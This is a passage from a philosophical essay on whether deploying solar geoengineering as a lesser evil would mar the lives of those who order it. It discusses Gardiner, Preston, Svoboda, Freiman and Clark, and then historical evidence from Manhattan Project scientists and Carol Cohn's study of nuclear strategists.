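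Preston's talk of amends has the same limit. Suppose a factory poisons one village's well, and its remorseful owner pipes in clean water from a stream that a second village depends on. He has made amends to the first village, but the second now has a complaint that his remorse does not settle. Injections that protected one region from floods but dried out another would be similar. To avoid wronging anyone new, the owner would have to find water for the second village too, at his own expense. Likewise, the countries that caused the warming would have to pay the farmers who lost their rain. Preston does not claim that every geoengineering programme would meet this standard, and he leaves open whether people should go ahead despite "the further tarnish" that might result.

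He also suggests weighing the stain against other harms. Even if geoengineering tarnishes us, that may be less bad than exposing millions of people to drought, disease and hunger. This is surely right as advice about what to do, but it doesn't answer Gardiner's claim about marring, because a marring evil is by definition one that the agent was justified in choosing.

### People who caused none of the emissions

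Preston writes that "we" are already blighted, meaning the people who knew about the danger and kept emitting. Gardiner had distinguished those who cause the emergency from those who must choose how to respond to it. Preston's reply works for the first group, including those who must also choose, such as an official from a rich country that did nothing.

The president of a small island state whose people emitted almost nothing gets no comfort from hearing that the damage has already been done. If ordering the injections would mar her life, it would be the first thing to do so. Nor can she make amends for a wrong that other people did, though she can help to put it right. Her better defence is that she shows none of the faults that Gardiner attributes to the emitters. Like the official in the naturally warming world, she can then be charged only with knowingly harming innocent people to protect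 others. Preston's reply is most useful to the people who have most to answer for, which is strange for a defence of choosing the lesser evil.

### Svoboda's case against the dilemma

Toby Svoboda's reply depends on the difference between those who cause an emergency and those who must respond to it. In his 2015 article, he defended the rule that people should choose the best of their bad options, though he did not endorse the four-step argument that uses this rule to support deploying solar geoengineering in a climate emergency. He was responding to an objection he attributed to Gardiner, that an emergency might be a genuine moral dilemma in which even the best option would be wrong.

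In *The Ethics of Climate Engineering*, Svoboda (2017) removed the emergency from the argument. He says people might not detect an emergency early enough to act, and saving an ice sheet at the last moment might take so much cooling that it did damage elsewhere. A small rise in sea level is an emergency for an island but not for a country with high ground, and a dishonest government could declare an emergency to get its way. In the new version, he argues that in any likely future where all the options have serious moral problems, the best one, all things considered, would probably include some solar geoengineering, perhaps alongside long-term emissions cuts. The rule about choosing the best bad option stays the same, and so does the objection from dilemmas.

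His first argument against that objection relies on the principle that people ought to do only what they can do. In a genuine dilemma a person cannot do as she ought, so if the principle has no exceptions, there are no such dilemmas, about the climate or anything else. Svoboda allows that there might be exceptions for people who have trapped themselves. A man who promises to watch a film with one friend and to go for a walk with another at the same time has to break a promise, and perhaps breaking either one would be wrong. That isn't very mysterious, because he could have avoided the trap by behaving properly earlier. A climate emergency may look similar, since timely emissions cuts would have prevented it.

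But a dilemma is self-imposed only if the person who faces it also created it. A later generation may have to deal with an earlier one's emissions, and the island state has to deal with other countries' emissions. The group that deploys the technology could also include both members who should have cut their emissions and members who had no such duty. Svoboda thinks it would then be unfair to condemn everyone for what some of them did. He also rejects the idea that only the guilty members would act wrongly, because then a single deployment would be both wrong and not wrong.

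The last step is too quick. Suppose two colleagues publish a collection of letters that one of them had promised the writer to keep private. Only the one who promised does wrong by publishing, although both publish the same book. The argument about generations also works better for people than for states. If a country that emitted heavily in 2010 deploys the technology in 2060, nearly all its officials will be new, but it will be the same country. Anyone who thinks that states can act wrongly may still say that the country trapped itself. Svoboda is right, though, that this defense of the dilemma does not cover the island.

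His other main argument is that dilemmas leave people without guidance. He says that if every option is wrong, it would be very odd to hold that people morally ought to take one of them. Moral theory would then fail when people most needed it, even if one option would do far less harm than the rest.

A defender of dilemmas can reply that some wrong acts are worse than others, so there is some guidance even in a dilemma. For example, the defender can sensibly tell the man with two promises to keep his word to the friend who would be more hurt if he broke it. But the defender cannot say that the man acted rightly if he takes this advice. The defender also cannot say that an official acted rightly in choosing the least harmful option after careful thought, and Svoboda reasonably finds that hard to accept.

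### The Satisfied and the Tentative Geoengineer

Svoboda still thinks the objection contains something true, and he invents a character, the Satisfied Geoengineer, to illustrate it. The Satisfied Geoengineer accepts the lesser-evil argument and helps carry out the injections. Since they were the best option, he sees nothing morally suspect about them, and he gives no further thought to the people they harm.

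The Tentative Geoengineer supports deployment in the same circumstances but reasons differently, starting from the harm and injustice that the injections could cause. She says that people ought to cut emissions so that nobody will need the injections, and she would support the injections only if the cuts did not come and every other option was worse. If a critic says that deployment would be wrong even then, she asks what else people ought to do.

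Svoboda thinks the Satisfied Geoengineer lacks agent-regret. People who deploy the technology should regret both that past wrongdoing made it necessary and that their own action causes harm and injustice. They can feel both regrets without wishing they had refused, but the Satisfied Geoengineer feels neither. Svoboda compares him to a version of Williams's lorry driver who regrets the child's death only as an onlooker would.

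Only the second regret clearly fits Williams's idea. If the island's president regrets that other countries burned so much coal, she regrets it as any bystander could, because she had no part in it. An official from one of those countries may owe more than regret, since her country, and perhaps she herself, did something wrong. The drought that the injections cause gives both of them a reason for agent-regret.

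The two characters are useful for the sign reading because they show how little we can learn about a person from the decision alone. The Satisfied Geoengineer and a regretful colleague might sign the same order on the same day. A critic who wants to know which of them is callous must find out what each thinks about the drought and whether either did anything to prevent the choice from arising. In his 2017 book, Svoboda adds a practical reason to care about character. He says that some uses of the technology might be just, but that a greedy government could not be trusted to keep to them.

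### What the reply leaves standing

The article does not fully answer Gardiner's claim about marred lives. Svoboda argues that the official would not be acting wrongly if deployment was the best option. But a person incurs a marring evil, in Gardiner's sense, by making a justified choice, so Gardiner can agree with Svoboda and still say that the choice counts against her life. On Gardiner's weak definition of a dilemma, the act need only be reprehensible in some sense, so an official can face a dilemma and still do exactly what she ought to do. This is consistent with the principle that people ought to do only what they can do, and the official has all the guidance she needs. Gardiner had already accepted in 2013, two years before the article appeared, that geoengineering could be justified.

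The difference between the two claims is clearest in the 2017 version. Svoboda reports the worry that some acts are "inherently marring" even if a person has no choice but to perform them, and that engineering the planet may be one of them. He then says that this supports the idea that deployment could be impermissible. It does so only if every act that mars a life is also wrong, but Gardiner's definition allows an act to mar a life without being wrong.

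Svoboda originally faults the Satisfied Geoengineer for ignoring the failure that led to the crisis, the bad effects of the injections, and the moral impact that deployment may have on the lives of those who carry it out. The two regrets Svoboda recommends concern the first two. Svoboda does not return to the third, which is the one Gardiner cared about.

A supporter could fill the gap by treating agent-regret as a rival explanation. Gardiner noticed that a choice like Sophie's is hard to live with and inferred that it might count against her life. But it is also hard for Williams's driver to live with having hit a child who ran into the road, and hardly anyone thinks less of his life, morally, because of it. So a person can have good reason for lasting regret without deserving a negative judgement. If the same is true of the official, regret explains what she would feel without the further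 assumption that her life is marred.

The comparison is imperfect because the driver did not know he would hit anyone, whereas the official expects the drought. Walzer might say that his dirty-handed politician is guilty, and his critics might say that she deserves sympathy for having to choose. Svoboda does not settle that dispute. Even so, the rival explanation shifts the burden of proof to Gardiner, who would need to say what the negative judgement adds once we grant that the official chose rightly, took no pleasure in it and regrets what she did to the farmers.

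Svoboda summarized his position in 2017 by saying that questions of permissibility differ from questions of value, so an act can be very bad in some moral sense and still be permissible. Gardiner could accept all of this. He thinks one bad thing about such an act may be what it does to the life of the person who performs it.

### Regret over a working life

On the change reading, taking part gradually makes people worse. This raises a different difficulty for Svoboda, who says that someone who deploys the technology ought to feel regret but does not predict that anyone will keep feeling it. The regret would have to last a long time, since the injections may continue for decades.

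Suppose the young atmospheric chemist joins the programme as a Tentative Geoengineer. In her first year she often thinks about the farmers and argues for emissions cuts. By her fifteenth year she runs a department. She still calls the injections regrettable in every annual report, but she no longer asks whether they are needed. She has become something close to a Satisfied Geoengineer without changing her mind about the argument. Arendt described this forgetting, and nothing in the idea of agent-regret prevents it.

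The people who take over from her may find it harder still. Someone who joins in the thirtieth year did not choose to start the injections, and a sudden stop would bring a burst of dangerous warming. To him, keeping the aircraft flying may feel like maintaining a dam. He takes part in the harm just as she did, but he may never decide to cause it.

So regret answers the change reading only if it lasts after the work becomes routine, and the best evidence that it has lasted is what people do. The chemist's regret has lasted if she still looks for a way to end the programme, presses for payments to the farmers, and would say publicly if the rainfall figures turned out worse than expected. If an official feels terrible every night and does none of this, the feeling remains but does little good. Similarly, Walzer distrusted private suffering because nobody else can check it.

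### What is permissible when others do wrong

The year after Svoboda's article on regret, he and the philosopher David Morrow approached lesser evils through the theory of justice. Ideal theory describes what a society would do if everyone in it acted justly, and non-ideal theory describes what to do when some people will not. A perfectly just world would have cut its emissions long ago and would not need sulphate injection. In *Geoengineering and Non-Ideal Theory*, Morrow and Svoboda (2016) argue that this is no objection to using it in the actual world. A world without wrongdoing would also have no criminals to punish or victims to protect, but punishment and protection are sometimes right in ours.

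This somewhat weakens a question that Gardiner thought revealing. He observed that in tragic circumstances people ask, "Has it really come to this?" They might well ask it about a refuge for battered women, but the need for a refuge is to the shame of the violent husbands, not the people who run it. Injections could likewise be evidence of a terrible failure without reflecting badly on the people who ordered them.

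Morrow and Svoboda think that a policy must pass two tests, even when others have acted wrongly. First, the harm and injustice it causes must be in proportion to the good it does. They think a programme might pass this test if it gave several billion people time to adapt to climate change but caused periodic droughts in some regions. A programme would fail if it drastically reduced rainfall in the Sahel, on the southern edge of the Sahara, for moderate savings in North America and Western Europe. Second, the policy must be better, as a matter of justice, than any politically feasible alternative. The first test makes the lesser-evil argument more demanding, since even the best policy available could do too much harm for the good it achieved.

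The second test depends on what counts as feasible. An alternative is feasible for a government if the government has the resources to make the effort the alternative deserves, and if that effort would have a reasonable chance of getting it adopted. Suppose, with invented figures, that emissions cuts together with carefully shared injections would relieve 100 units of injustice and cause 10. Injections by a small group of countries, with no cuts and no compensation, would relieve 60 units and cause 20. The first plan has the better ratio, ten to one against three to one. A rich country that could get the first plan adopted with a serious effort, but does not want to pay for it, is to blame if it adopts the second. Its own selfishness does not make the better plan infeasible. The island state can truthfully say that other countries refused the better plan, so it may be free to choose the worse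 one.

This is a more exact version of Gardiner's complaint about convenient arguments, and a reader can accept it without believing in marred lives. If the rich country and the island made the same choice and cited the same lesser-evil argument, only the rich country would deserve blame, because only it had made the argument's premise true. Preston's emitters cannot escape this charge by saying that they are already blighted, because refusing to adopt the better plan would be a new failure, separate from their past one.

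Morrow and Svoboda give solar geoengineering only weak support, and give much stronger support to some methods of removing carbon dioxide from the air. A single powerful state or a small coalition could start injecting sulphate fairly easily. But it would probably design the programme to suit its own weather, and would leave out many of the people at risk, including indigenous communities. A programme in which all of them had a say would be fairer, but the countries involved might never agree on how much to cool the planet. Any acceptable programme would also need a gradual way to stop, which requires the emissions cuts governments had been unwilling to make.

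They add a point about power that weakens Svoboda's earlier use of the island state. Strong countries would presumably not let a coalition of small islands change the climate against their wishes. The islands have the best excuse for choosing the lesser evil, but most of the countries best able to choose it helped make it necessary.

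## Freiman's defence of choosing the lesser evil, 2022–2026

In *Picking Our Poison*, the philosopher Christopher Freiman (2022) thinks that people who are to blame for an emergency still ought to take the least harmful way out of it. On this view, a rich country that let its emissions rise for decades can still argue for sulphate injection as the lesser evil, even though it cannot use the island state's excuse. Critics may reply that the country lost the right to argue that way through its own neglect, but Freiman disagrees.

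Freiman argues that if people are forced to choose between catastrophic environmental harm and geoengineering, and geoengineering is less harmful, they ought to geoengineer. Gardiner had suggested that even then it might be wrong. Freiman does not claim that anyone will face this choice, and his argument only concerns what people ought to do. Since Gardiner's marring evils are choices that people were justified in making, a critic could accept Freiman's claim and still think that the official who orders the injections has a marred life. Any reply to that critic has to come from Freiman's examples.

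### Larry the surgeon

Freiman considers a surgeon called Larry who, through his own fault, can save either three people or one other, but not all four. Freiman takes it as obvious that Larry should save the three. Larry's earlier failure is no reason to save fewer people now, just as a country's failure to cut emissions is no reason to let a catastrophe happen.

Suppose that another surgeon faces the same choice because a flood has wrecked her operating theatre. She too should save the three. We would think worse of Larry than of her, but only because of what he did earlier. Saving the three doesn't add to his fault, whereas walking out would. In a note, Freiman also endorses Preston's claim that the emitters have already done the moral damage. That reply is weaker because it seems to make further wrongdoing matter less, when Larry can still disgrace himself by choosing wrongly.

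The family of the fourth patient, who dies, may not be satisfied, because Larry owed that patient care too and made it impossible to give. Svoboda left open the possibility that people who trap themselves this way face a genuine dilemma, and Larry may be one of them. If so, he wrongs that patient even while doing the best he can, so the case shows what he should do but not that he is blameless.

The case also lacks the feature that makes geoengineering troubling, which is that the injections would take rain from farmers who might otherwise have been safe. Larry only fails to save the fourth patient. A closer parallel would be a case in which Larry has let the hospital run out of a drug that three patients need, and can save them only by taking a fourth patient's supply, leaving that patient to die. Many people would say that he must not take it. Even someone who thought he should would probably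 expect him to feel differently about it afterwards than a surgeon who had run out of time.

### A parent who expects to fail

Freiman's other main example is a parent with an addiction. Ideally, the parent would overcome it and look after the child properly. But a parent who won't do that should arrange for someone else to have custody. Similarly, people who expect not to cut emissions enough should prepare for the consequences, even though they ought to make the cuts.

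Clark (2023) objects to reasoning this way about one's own behaviour. Her paper, *How to Argue About Solar Geoengineering*, is about what each side in the debate assumes about future politics. She writes that the head of a fossil-fuel company cannot coherently take it as given that fossil-fuel executives will go on acting wrongly, because that executive's own conduct is part of what makes it true. Clark warns her educated and fairly powerful readers against the same mistake.

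The parent may have a better excuse than the executive, since addiction is partly beyond a person's control. But the child would need a guardian even if the parent were just selfish. So Freiman is right that people should plan for failures they can predict, though Clark is also right that predicting their own failure doesn't excuse them. A minister who says "we will never cut emissions, so we need sulphate" may be recommending a sensible precaution while also admitting a fault.

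The comparison with custody also suggests what a decent plan would look like. The parent gives up control to someone more reliable, who has agreed to take the child. A country that followed this example would let the countries most at risk help decide how much to cool the planet, and would pay for the harm. Gardiner and Obst, in *Beware the Toll dodgers*, defend conditions of this general kind, the Tollgate Principles, which are meant to set out what it takes to be ethically serious about pursuing the technology. A country that wanted the injections but rejected all such conditions would look much less like the parent in Freiman's story.

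### Blameless researchers and the charge of hubris

Larry and the parent are both at fault, but the young atmospheric chemist need not be. In a note he credits to a referee, Freiman describes people who try to win support for other climate policies but foresee that they may not persuade enough of the public. They seem blameless if they research geoengineering as a backup, and even if they deploy it. It matters that they have done their best elsewhere. A chemist who campaigns for emissions cuts can reasonably plan for other people's failure. Clark allows this kind of reasoning, but the executive cannot use it.

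But even if she did not cause the emergency, that does not settle how she may treat the people her work affects. *Who May Geoengineer?* applies the idea of dirty hands to marginalised groups that face a hard choice because of other people's injustice. If these groups geoengineered, they would probably harm others who are also marginalised or oppressed. The injustice done to them may change how we judge their choice without necessarily making it right.

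People who did nothing to cause the warming could still be charged with hubris, here meaning excessive confidence in their power to control the climate. Freiman replies that people can also show hubris by refusing to consider geoengineering. Anyone who rules it out is relying on something else to prevent a catastrophe, and the alternative may be to transform the world economy at unprecedented speed. He argues that risk aversion is itself a reason for caution about economic change on such a scale. He also rejects the idea that geoengineering should be unthinkable, because people need to know the risk of not using it.

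This is a fair reply to someone who is sure that the cuts will come in time, but it is less convincing against someone who expects them to fail and still trusts no government to control the planet's temperature. That person may be too pessimistic, but she is hardly arrogant. Hubris seems to depend on how confidently people hold their views and whether they would change them. A researcher who runs small trials and would stop if they went badly shows less hubris than a campaigner who will not look at the results.

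Thompson (2025) accepts part of this defence and rejects the rest. He argues that human beings have an obligation to manage the planet and can do so without hubris, but that no virtuous manager would develop or deploy solar geoengineering. He thinks it is reasonable to believe that deploying it as a lesser evil would present future generations with a genuine moral dilemma, which makes the prospect a moral emergency for virtuous people today. Larry's case helps answer this argument. A virtuous surgeon would never have got into Larry's position, but it doesn't follow that Larry should let the three patients die. Thompson's argument is stronger when applied to the present, because people can still avoid the emergency and a good manager would put much more effort into preventing it than into preparing for it.

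Freiman therefore shows that people can choose geoengineering without being reckless, arrogant or guilty of causing the crisis, so the choice alone is not a sign that they are. Some people who choose it may still be all three, and Freiman grants that Gardiner may well be right about moral corruption.

### Harm moved onto new people

Gardiner's remaining objection was that geoengineering would harm innocent people who might have escaped the harms of warming. Freiman answers that we already accept such policies. One of his examples is vaccination, which in rare cases kills. Decarbonisation also harms people. Workers have died in accidents at wind turbines, and making solar panels can involve silane, an explosive gas. We don't conclude from these harms that governments should let diseases spread or keep burning coal.

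The turbine worker is a weak parallel, since he took a paid job he knew was risky. But decarbonisation can also harm people who made no such choice, for instance by raising energy prices for poor households or closing the mine that supports a town. Vaccination is a closer parallel, because the child who dies did not choose the risk. However, the vaccine was also likely to protect that child, while the injections may not be likely to protect a particular farmer.

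Suppose, to use invented figures, that unchecked warming would give every farmer a 30 per cent chance of ruin, and that injections would reduce that to 10 per cent but add a 5 per cent chance of ruin from drought. Each farmer's risk falls from 30 to 15 per cent, so each has a reason to accept, even though some will lose farms they would otherwise have kept. Now suppose better models show that the drought will be concentrated in one valley, where the injections raise each farmer's risk from 30 to 60 per cent. Unlike the vaccinated child, the farmers there are being asked to suffer for everyone else.

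Freiman also considers compensation. In an example he takes from the philosopher Eric Mack, a person who would otherwise freeze to death may break into an empty cabin but must pay the owner for the damage. Freiman suggests that a view like Mack's might permit geoengineering as the only way to avoid a catastrophe while requiring those who benefit to compensate those it harms. Hardly anyone would think that breaking into the cabin marred the person's life, but money can repair that damage. If geoengineering causes a drought that kills people, the compensation goes to their relatives rather than to the people harmed most.

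### Harming through one's own agency

The parallels with vaccination and decarbonisation show that we sometimes accept harming a few people through our own actions in order to protect many. The doctrine of double effect offers an explanation. According to this old principle, causing a harm on purpose is morally worse than causing the same harm as a side effect. In *Carbon Emissions, Stratospheric Aerosol Injection, and Unintended Harms*, Preston uses a version with four conditions:

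1. The agent aims at a good end.
2. The means are morally acceptable.
3. The agent may foresee the harm but does not intend it.
4. The good is important enough to justify the harm.

In Preston's version, meeting the conditions reduces an agent's blame but does not remove it. He imagines an agent who emitted the carbon and now injects the sulphate, with overwhelming evidence that the injections will do more good than harm. The agent wants to reduce suffering and does not want the droughts, and the benefits are large, so all four conditions hold if managing the climate is not inherently wrong. They can also hold for a country that burns coal to escape poverty, but much less easily for luxury emissions. Preston concludes that the agent who injects the sulphate may be no more to blame for the droughts than for the harm its emissions do, and perhaps less.

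Two of Preston's reasons for "perhaps less" are weak. The first is that nobody can be certain who will suffer from the injections, or how much, whereas the victims of warming are already visible. But a man who fires into a crowd doesn't know whom he will hit either, and that doesn't excuse him. The second is that the injections resemble an act under duress, which the law treats more leniently. In Preston's example, though, the agent's own emissions created the pressure, which weakens the claim to leniency. The island state could plead duress much more convincingly.

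Preston himself raises another objection, drawing on Philippa Foot. In her example, a flood is rising in a cave and a man is stuck in the only way out. The others can't dynamite him and then say they intended only to clear the exit, because the two are too close. Perhaps a beneficial change in the climate and a harmful one are also too close for an official to intend only the first. But the cavers' plan depends on what the dynamite does to the man, while the injections would work even better if every farmer kept his rain, so the drought looks like a real side effect.

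That could change as the technology improves. Preston reports a suggestion by Joshua Horton and David Keith that scientists might learn to adjust the injections to avoid harming the people least able to bear it. This would probably be an improvement, but an official would then be deciding whose harvests to put at risk, much as Sophie had to decide which child to give up. The official still wouldn't want anyone's crops to fail, but could no longer say that the weather determined who was harmed.

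Another principle, the doctrine of doing and allowing, holds that it is worse to do harm than to let it happen. Holstein (2015), in *Solar Radiation Management Through an Ethical Lens*, examines how David Morrow uses both principles to identify moral constraints on solar geoengineering. On her reading, he argues that imposing harm by engineering the climate is worse than allowing it through emissions. She objects that he overlooks a third option, low-risk emissions cuts, and that he looks at the intentions of individual emitters when governments and oil companies have the real power.

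Her first objection applies only while the cuts can still work, and Freiman's conditional assumes that they no longer can. Morrow's contrast has a more serious problem, because emitting is also something people do. A country that has warmed the planet and then refuses to cool it is choosing between two harms of its own making, not just letting a natural disaster happen. The island state would only allow harm if it did nothing, but would do harm if it injected. The doctrine would then count more heavily against the innocent island than against the guilty emitter, which makes it a poor guide to whose life the choice would mar.

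Double effect gives the official a partial defence against blame, and the health minister's example shows that a person can knowingly cause deaths without any obvious mark against her life. So Freiman has good reason to deny that harming through one's own agency is enough to mar someone. But these points don't refute the verdict reading, because Gardiner's judgement does not depend on blame, and the farmers in the valley are worse placed than the vaccinated child. A defender of that reading still has to explain why this difference should count against the official rather than just give the farmers a claim to assistance.

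### How badly will people behave?

Freiman's defence assumes that people are forced to choose, and that the geoengineering they choose is the less harmful option. *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering*, an essay in Breakthrough Journal, challenges the first assumption. It argues that states of emergency are easy to manufacture, so governments are far more likely to deploy the technology in a fake emergency than in a real one. Freiman's defence would not justify deployment in a fake emergency, but a government could still cite it.

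Clark questions how people reach the second. Many supporters think the world needs geoengineering because governments will act badly on emissions, but then assume that the same governments will use it responsibly. Gardiner had made a similar complaint about Crutzen's supporters. Clark finds the opposite inconsistency among critics. In 2022 more than sixty scientists and other academics signed a letter proposing an international agreement not to use solar geoengineering. They thought the current world order could not control the technology fairly, but that it could decarbonise if it took the right steps.

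She herself proposes assuming throughout that powerful political actors will keep advancing what they take to be their own interests. What well-meaning people should do depends on exactly how the others will misbehave. For example, if half of a group building a dam sit drinking coffee, the rest should work harder and finish it. But if the idlers come back at night to steal the materials, the rest may do better to prepare for the flood.

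On Clark's assumption, the choice is roughly between two bad futures. Without research, emissions fall too slowly and nobody can relieve the worst effects quickly. With research, emissions fall even more slowly, rich countries set the global temperature to suit themselves, and the injections might suddenly stop, but later decision-makers may be able to prevent some of the suffering. Clark does not say which future is better. She argues only that research could be worth doing even if it led to further wrongdoing, and that deciding whether it is requires comparing the two futures.

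Freiman does fairly well by this standard. He is pessimistic about climate politics, but he notes that geoengineering requires less collective action than its alternatives, so it could work even among selfish governments. Clark defends Horton and Keith in a similar way. Marion Hourdequin had asked why rich countries that wouldn't cut emissions to help the poor would put them first when using geoengineering. Clark answers that Horton and Keith expect the poor to benefit only as a by-product. But the same pessimism is a problem for Mack's cabin. If governments are selfish, they probably won't pay the farmers, and Freiman's conditional should then apply to geoengineering without compensation, which might still be the lesser evil, but by a smaller margin.

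### From last resort to ordinary policy

Most supporters of solar geoengineering insist that it must not delay emissions cuts. Clark (2025), in *Solar geoengineering, delay, and addiction*, argues that common arguments for it imply that it should. Suppose governments should adopt policies that reduce costs unless there is an important reason not to. This principle favours safe injections because they would reduce the cost of warming. It also favours moving away from fossil fuels more slowly, and so emitting more, as long as the injections prevented the extra damage. A slower move would be cheaper because, for example, it would leave more time to retrain workers and use up existing power stations.

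Economic models used in climate policy give the same result. Drawing on one study, Clark calculates that adding solar geoengineering to the model raises the recommended total emissions by roughly 600 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about fifteen years of emissions at today's rate. Modellers can still deny that they favour delay if they define it as cutting emissions more slowly than the new optimum, but other people naturally take the word to mean cutting them more slowly than we should have without the technology.

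Supporters often compare the injections to painkillers, which are worth taking even though they don't cure the injury. Clark replies that a painkiller can also let a man keep lifting heavy loads until his back is worse. With the injections, though, later generations would inherit the addiction, because they would have to continue them until they had removed the extra carbon dioxide, or else face a sudden burst of warming. By one estimate she cites, capturing 30 billion tonnes a year directly from the air would take more than half as much energy as the world now uses. She concludes only that governments should not use geoengineering to slow emissions cuts, not that it is always wrong.

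Freiman's conditional is about a last resort, so it does not recommend this use of the technology. But the chemist could move from the last resort to this use without noticing. In her first year, she studies sulphate as something the world might need if everything else failed. Ten years later, her results go into a model that calculates the cheapest way to meet a temperature target, and she finds its slower schedule for emissions cuts reasonable. She may have changed her mind for good reasons if she has weighed the burden on later generations, but something has gone wrong with her if she has stopped thinking about them because the model doesn't include them.

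Breakthrough Journal asserts a different change, that many advocates have come to see climate change as more catastrophic, at least partly to justify using the technology. If so, the work changes people's beliefs about the emergency as well as their feelings about the remedy. But people who already feared a catastrophe may also be the ones who became advocates. Freiman's examples cannot settle whether the work changes people, because Larry chooses once and the parent hands over the child, while the chemist has to keep working with the lesser evil for decades.

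## Studies of whether such work changes moral attitudes, 1945–2026

No published study appears to have questioned people before they joined a weapons laboratory or a geoengineering programme and again after years of working there. Without such a study, nobody can say with much confidence whether the work would change the atmospheric chemist. The existing evidence comes from a secret ballot, memoirs, fieldwork among nuclear specialists, interviews with prison staff and some short experiments. Except in the experiments, a critic can usually object that the people who joined or stayed were different to begin with.

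### The scientists who built the bomb

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. In July 1945, after Germany had surrendered, the physicist Arthur Compton asked Farrington Daniels, director of the project's Chicago laboratory, to poll the staff on what to do with the weapon. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported 150 votes.

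| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in America with Japanese representatives present, then a chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
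| Keep the weapon secret and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Of the 150 people who voted, 127 wanted something more restrained than the first option. One would expect fewer to do so if three years of weapons work had made them indifferent to its victims. But the result is less reassuring than it looks, because the second option, a "military demonstration in Japan", might have meant bombing a base with people in it. The first two options together drew 61 per cent of the vote, and only 19 people ruled out military use altogether.

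The poll cannot show whether attitudes changed, because nobody had polled the same people in 1942. The sample was not random either. Daniels gave the questions to eight section chiefs, who showed them to some of their staff, and about two-thirds of the eligible academic staff voted. JF Ptak Science Books (2008) gives the number at Chicago as about 250. The scientists at Los Alamos, who were assembling the bomb, did not take part.

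Leo Szilard, the laboratory's chief physicist, was collecting signatures in the same month. His first draft of *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* asked the president not to use atomic bombs at all in the present phase of the war, and 59 people at Chicago signed it. To widen support, he wrote a milder version, which allowed that the bomb might be used if Japan knew the detailed surrender terms and still refused them. Seventy people, including Szilard, signed that version.

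The final text of *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945) contains an early version of the tarnishing objection. Its signers warned that if the United States used its lead without restraint, it would lose moral standing abroad and "in our own eyes". They thought this would make it harder for the country to bring atomic weapons under control. They were warning about a use of the bomb they considered unjustified, so the petition doesn't address the harder case of a justified lesser evil. But it shows that people building such a weapon could still worry about what using it would do to them.

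It is hard to judge how typical the seventy signers of Szilard's petition were. At least twelve worked in biology or health rather than on the bomb itself. Officials later drew up lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often recorded when they had left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the petition with the signers' job titles, infers that officials used the lists to retaliate. Others might have agreed with Szilard but not signed because they expected retaliation.

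Seventeen scientists still doing atomic research for peaceful purposes said the use of the bomb had horrified them, according to *Scientists Horrified*, a September 1945 news report in Papers Past. Their spokesman, Samuel Allison, who had helped direct the first test explosion, had hoped that dropping a bomb on an uninhabited island, for example, would be enough.

### Why one physicist left and others stayed

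Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos from Britain, left before any of this. He had joined because he thought only a bomb in Allied hands could deter Hitler from using one. When he learned in late 1944 that the Germans had given up their own project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. According to the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he had been very unhappy while doing the work. In his case, the project did not weaken the scruple he arrived with.

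In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an essay he wrote forty years later, Rotblat asked why others who had shared his fear of Germany did not leave the project too. The most common reason they gave him was scientific curiosity. They wanted to know whether the calculations were right, and would join the debate about using the bomb after the test. Others wanted to wait until the war was over, because the bomb might end the fighting with Japan and save American lives. A few agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers.

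The curious scientists still remembered that the bomb was an evil, unlike Arendt's officials, who had supposedly forgotten the evil of their own work. They put off the moral question until after the test, which left only three weeks before Hiroshima to answer it. The argument about saving American lives is different because it may have been an honest change of mind. A man can join a project for one good reason and stay for another. But if he would not have joined in 1943 for the second reason alone, he needs to explain what changed, and the fact that he already worked on the project explains little.

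Rotblat thought that all these people were a minority. He wrote that most scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it. If that is true, it counts against the change reading, since the project could not erode scruples that people never had. But he did not survey anyone, he was looking back after four decades, and because he had resigned on principle, he may not have been the fairest judge of colleagues who stayed. The Chicago vote suggests that many people, at least in that laboratory, had views about how the government should use their work.

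His departure also illustrates the selection problem. When the most troubled person in a laboratory leaves, the remaining staff are less troubled on average, even though nobody has changed his mind. After a series of such departures, an outsider who visited Los Alamos in 1943 and again in 1945 could easily conclude that the people who stayed had become less troubled by the work.

### Learning to talk like a nuclear planner

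Carol Cohn, who went among American nuclear planners as a critic of their work, wrote the best-known description of this kind of change. In the summer of 1984 she was one of 48 college teachers at a two-week workshop on nuclear strategy. The lecturers' abstract way of speaking appalled and fascinated her, and she stayed for a year at the university centre that ran the workshop, attending lectures, talking to analysts and interviewing graduate students. In *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals*, Cohn (1987) set out to explain how such people could think as they did, and came to ask how she had started to think that way herself.

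Carol Cohn liked many of the defense intellectuals she studied and thought them unusually charming, humorous and decent. She was struck by their vocabulary, in which dead civilians were "collateral damage" and burning a city was a "countervalue attack". Learning it took effort but was fun. It made her feel like an insider and gave her a sense of control over the subject, and the more she talked this way, the less nuclear war frightened her. She could discuss the weapons for days without thinking of the people they would burn.

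Cohn also faced social pressure. She tried for a while to ask her questions in ordinary English, but gave up because the analysts treated her as ignorant or simple-minded. Anyone who used the word "peace" sounded like an activist instead of an expert.

She thought plainer words would not have solved the problem, because the theory itself was about weapons. In one of her examples, two countries have missiles that each carry a single warhead. Destroying a missile in its silo takes about two warheads, so a country that strikes first uses up two missiles for every one it destroys. A writer on strategy had concluded that the aggressor therefore "ends up worse off" than its victim. His missile count was correct, but the victim might have just suffered a thousand nuclear explosions, while the aggressor's territory was untouched. If each missile carries ten warheads instead, one missile can in theory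 destroy five, and strategists say there is an incentive to strike first, which they can also conclude without counting any people.

The most telling passage is about an insight Cohn was proud of. After struggling to compare two arms-control proposals, she saw that both assumed things she didn't accept, such as that the arms race should be managed rather than ended. She then realised she had known this before she came to the centre but had forgotten it, she writes, "at least functionally, if not absolutely". That phrase describes well the kind of forgetting Arendt's charge requires. Cohn would have agreed with the point whenever asked, but she had stopped using it when she reasoned.

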